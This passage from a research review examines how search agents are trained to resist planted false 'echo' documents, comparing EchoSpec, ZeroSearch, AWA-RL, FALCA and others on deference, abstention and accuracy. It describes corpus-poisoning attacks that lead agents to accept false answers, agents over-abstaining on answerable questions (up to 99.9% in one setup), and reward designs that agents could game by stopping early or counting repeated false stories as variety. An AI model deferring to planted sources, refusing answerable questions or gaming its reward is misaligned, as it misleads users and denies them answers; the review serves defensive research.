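EchoSpec subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the two abstentions get an advantage of about +0.07 and the wrong answers about −0.03. With λ = 1, these become +0.67 and −0.33, so a larger penalty favors abstaining more strongly, as its designers intended.

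Yang and colleagues say that the division removes λ from the training objective, but this is exactly true only for groups without a correct attempt. If one of the four wrong attempts had been right, an abstention would get −0.29 with λ = 0.1 and +0.45 with λ = 1, even after the division. Still, groups without a correct attempt are likely to be common on questions this hard, and the division gives them a lot of influence. At λ = 0.1, an abstention in such a group gets +1.41, while the single correct attempt in the mixed group gets +2.22. Without the division, these figures are 0.07 and 0.88, so the model learns mainly from its correct attempts.

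With the division and λ = 0.1, the model was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Without the division, abstention on questions with deleted evidence rose gradually from 31.3% to 44.9% as λ increased from 0 to 0.2, while accuracy on the clean corpus fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

### Which parts of the training help

The full method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's deference to 14.3% with one echo and 28.9% with eight. On the Hearst question, the trained agent looked up Flannery, found that he had worked for Hearst, searched for Hearst's biography, and found the passage that gives 1887. The table shows results, in percent, with eight echoes when the researchers left out or changed parts of the training.

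| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Deference | Reach | Correct | Abstains when evidence is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 49.2 |
| Exact-match training | 67.7 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning only | 69.4 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 32.5 |
| Demonstrations only | 47.2 | 21.0 | 13.9 | 33.1 |
| Full method, demonstrations from the 7B model | 51.5 | 23.5 | 11.4 | 36.9 |
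| Full method without the penalty | 29.3 | 28.7 | 19.5 | 20.6 |
| Full method without the search bonus | 29.1 | 26.2 | 15.8 | 40.7 |
| Full method | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 37.6 |

Reinforcement learning without the demonstrations didn't help at all, although Yang and colleagues describe it as otherwise the same as the full method. Seeing false claims in training therefore doesn't seem to be enough if the agent never learns how to get past them. This version was trained only once, but chance is unlikely to explain how much worse it did than the full method.

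Demonstrations alone tripled reach and more than doubled the share of correct answers. Reinforcement learning then lowered deference by another 18 points. The quality of the demonstrations mattered a lot, since deference stayed above 50% when the 7B model produced its own with the same kind of note. The 32B model deferred on 63% of questions without the note, but it evidently followed the note more effectively than the 7B model did.

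Removing the penalty for wrong answers left deference about the same, so the penalty does not explain why the agent resists echoes. The agent also answered slightly more questions correctly without it. The penalty's main effect was to nearly double abstention when the evidence was missing. The search bonus made no clear difference with the 32B demonstrations. With the weaker 7B ones, it lowered deference from 56.0% to 51.5%, a drop about the size of the variation between training runs.

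Some of EchoSpec's improvement comes from better use of evidence. Yang and colleagues made the untrained 7B model search at least three times, told it to verify its answer, and hid passages it had already seen. Its reach rose to 27.5%, slightly above EchoSpec's, but it answered only 7.8% of questions correctly, compared with 16.7% for EchoSpec. EchoSpec also deferred less often once it had the primary evidence. It did so on 5.6% of questions in one test set and 13.0% in the other, compared with 25% to 34% for the versions in the earlier audit.

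The method worked about as well on other models, with deference of 30.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and 30.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also transferred to search engines the agent hadn't trained with (29.4% deference with BGE and 25.1% with BM25). Combining it with TrustRAG gave 12.8% deference, the lowest with the original search engine, and 19.0% correct answers. The two work well together because an agent that keeps searching can replace the results the filter removes.

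### How far the improvement goes

EchoSpec answers 27.3% of the questions correctly on the clean corpus and 16.7% with eight false echoes, a relative drop of more than a third. It does much better than the untrained model, but it still fails to answer most of the questions correctly in either condition.

Its abstentions are also poorly targeted. It abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was intact. That gap is no wider than the largest among the other models in the audit. The Llama version did better, abstaining on 52.5% of questions when the evidence was missing and 25.0% when it was intact, though Yang and colleagues trained it only once.

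The extra caution modestly lowers accuracy on ordinary questions. Across seven question sets, EchoSpec answered 34.9% of questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. EchoSpec declined about a quarter of the questions, and Search-R1 got 78% of those wrong.

A more worrying result is that EchoSpec was less effective against echoes written by a model other than the one used in training. It was trained on echoes from Qwen3-32B and deferred on 19.0% of questions when the test echoes came from that model, but on 38.8% when they came from Phi-4. Differences between the questions in the two test sets are unlikely to explain the gap, because the untrained model deferred at almost the same rate on both (57.1% and 60.5%).

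Most of the difference arose when the agent missed the primary evidence. In those cases it abstained on 30.6% of questions with the familiar echoes but only 15.2% with the unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that knowing the training generator's phrasing helps the agent abstain. The agent can't tell from the wording whether an echo is true, but it may still be able to tell echoes in general from Wikipedia passages. It may therefore partly have learned to recognise a style of page, and real misinformation won't come from the generator used in training.

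EchoSpec also assumes that the primary source is right. The training rewards the agent for reporting 1890 if Hearst's own article says so. This is sensible when the article has been updated, but it gives no protection if someone has falsified it. The researchers were able to identify the primary passage in advance because they used question sets that record it. Most questions on the open web have no such record, and the best source may not look like an encyclopedia.

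### Training on noisy documents

ZeroSearch's training included deliberately poor search results, but this clearly gave it no protection. With eight echoes, it had the highest deference of the seven released agents, 72.9%, though its margin over the next agent isn't meaningful.

The reason probably lies in what its developers meant by a poor document. To prepare the language model that stands in for the search engine, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, collected real search results and had a model judge whether each contained enough information to answer the query. They labelled it "useful" if it did and "noisy" if it didn't, and trained the stand-in to produce either kind on request. The probability of noisy documents at training step *i* of *m* is

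$$p_i = p_s + \frac{4^{i/m}-1}{3}\,(p_e-p_s)$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities. The formula keeps training easy at first. Halfway through, the probability has covered only a third of the distance between the two.

Most noisy documents in this sense fail to answer the query. Some may contain errors, but the procedure doesn't make them state a convincing false answer. An agent can do well in this training by ignoring documents without an answer and accepting the answers in the others. The reward, which is based on word overlap with the correct answer, gives it no reason to do more. Echoes always give an answer, so an agent that learned this habit would accept the false one.

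ZeroSearch may also have scored low because it learned from simulated web results, whereas Yang and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia passages. It rarely reached the primary evidence in those tests.

### Rewards for abstaining

AWA-RL rewards an agent for abstaining on questions that it is likely to get wrong. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, first measured how often a trained agent without this reward answered each training question correctly. The harder the question, the more the new agent earns for abstaining. If *p* is the earlier success rate, the basic reward is

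$$1-p^{\gamma}$$

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the earlier agent got a question right 30% of the time. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.70 and an attempt earns 0.30 on average, so the agent should abstain. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only about 0.21, and the agent should try. A second rule lowers the reward when the agent abstains more than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the agent abstains less.

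With γ = 0.2, the share of the agent's answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while overall accuracy, which also counts questions it didn't answer, fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. These are averages over three ordinary multi-hop question sets.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed reward for abstaining. A reward of just 0.05 led a model trained without prior demonstrations to abstain on 99.9% of questions. The cancellation that Yang and colleagues describe may partly explain this. When no attempt in a group succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation of its rewards gives a reward of 0.05 the same effect as one of 0.5.

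The effect of adding unanswerable questions to the training set was just as hard to control. When they made up 30% of the set, a model without prior demonstrations abstained on 52.2% of test questions, compared with only 1.8% for a model that had learned from demonstrations. A method that restores abstention in one model may therefore have almost no effect in another.

In Yang and colleagues' audit, AWA-RL was little better than the other released agents at resisting eight echoes, and it never abstained when the evidence was missing. This suggests that training an agent to recognize hard questions doesn't teach it to spot false sources. The earlier success rate comes from ordinary search results, so a question the agent usually gets right still counts as "easy" after someone plants a false answer. But the audit may not be a fair test of the method, because its set-up probably didn't suit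 the agent. The released agent abstained on at most 1.1% of ordinary questions in the audit, compared with 19.2% for the γ = 0.2 version in its developers' tests.

### Methods tested only on ordinary benchmarks

*RE-Searcher* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent state a goal before each search and then judge whether the results meet it. A second model checks these judgements, and the agent earns a reward when they are right. Without that reward, the agent's judgements were hardly better than chance.

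The paper describes the agent as more robust to misleading signals, but it tested this by adding, removing or replacing a word in the agent's first search query, then counting how many correct answers became wrong. The share was about 8.6 percentage points lower than for Search-R1. This shows that the agent recovers well from a bad query. That ability might also help against irrelevant documents, because they don't meet the goal of the search. But a false document does meet it. For example, if the goal is to find the year Hearst entered publishing, a page that wrongly says 1890 satisfies it.

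*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking whether an answer is true. It pairs a searching agent with a second agent, the Falsifier, which looks for evidence against each proposed answer. In one example, the searcher proposed Alibaba. The Falsifier found that Alibaba's listing year, its finance chief's background and that person's appointment date didn't fit the question, and the searcher then found the correct company, VNET.

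The trained system averaged 64.7 points on five search benchmarks with the Falsifier and 52.8 without it. Adding the Falsifier to an untrained model of the same size raised the average only from 51.8 to 55.5, so most of the benefit depends on training the agent to use the Falsifier's criticism.

Whether this would work against planted documents depends on what the Falsifier can check. The Alibaba answer failed because the question listed several conditions, and a wrong answer is unlikely to meet them all. But a false date for a real person violates no other condition, so the Falsifier would have to find the primary evidence. It uses the same search engine as the searcher, so it could find the same pages repeating the false date. But it has an incentive to keep looking after the first answer, which Search-R1 lacks.

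*Chaining the Evidence* rewards agents for showing how they reached an answer. A model breaks each training question into single facts, and the agent gets credit for a fact if it names the people or things involved, cites pages that support it, and connects it to the final answer. A correct answer with the best-supported chain in its group earns 1, a correct answer with no support earns 0.7, and a wrong answer earns 0. On the perfume question, this reward would favour an attempt that traced the singer step by step over one that took the first birthplace it saw.

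With a 30-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy on the BrowseComp benchmark to 24.8%, from 18.9% with training on the outcome alone. But it checks only whether the cited page supports the claim, so a false claim passes if the page states it. It also gives no reward for abstaining, so the agent still has an incentive to guess.

Two other projects address misinformation directly. In *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a system called WebFilter to restrict its queries to particular sources and filter out unreliable content. This could help on the real web, where some sites are much more reliable than others, and it would let agents act on the suspicion that the GPT-5 systems showed towards clickbait in Rousseau and colleagues' simulator. The reported gains are in answer quality and retrieval precision on question-answering benchmarks, which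 don't show how the system responds to a false page on a site it treats as reliable.

In *MetaResearcher*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose the most ambitious training environment, in which articles would change over time as journals retract findings and newspapers issue corrections. The corpus would also include fabricated articles in the style of respected sources, experts who contradict each other, and otherwise accurate pages with one false paragraph. They predict a 20% improvement in robustness but haven't run the experiments.

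The proposed reward could also make agents easier to mislead. Besides correct answers, it gives agents credit for finishing in few steps, admitting in their reasoning that a search went wrong, and visiting many different websites. An agent that stops at the first answer would get full credit for speed, and one that reads the same false story on eight websites would score well for variety.
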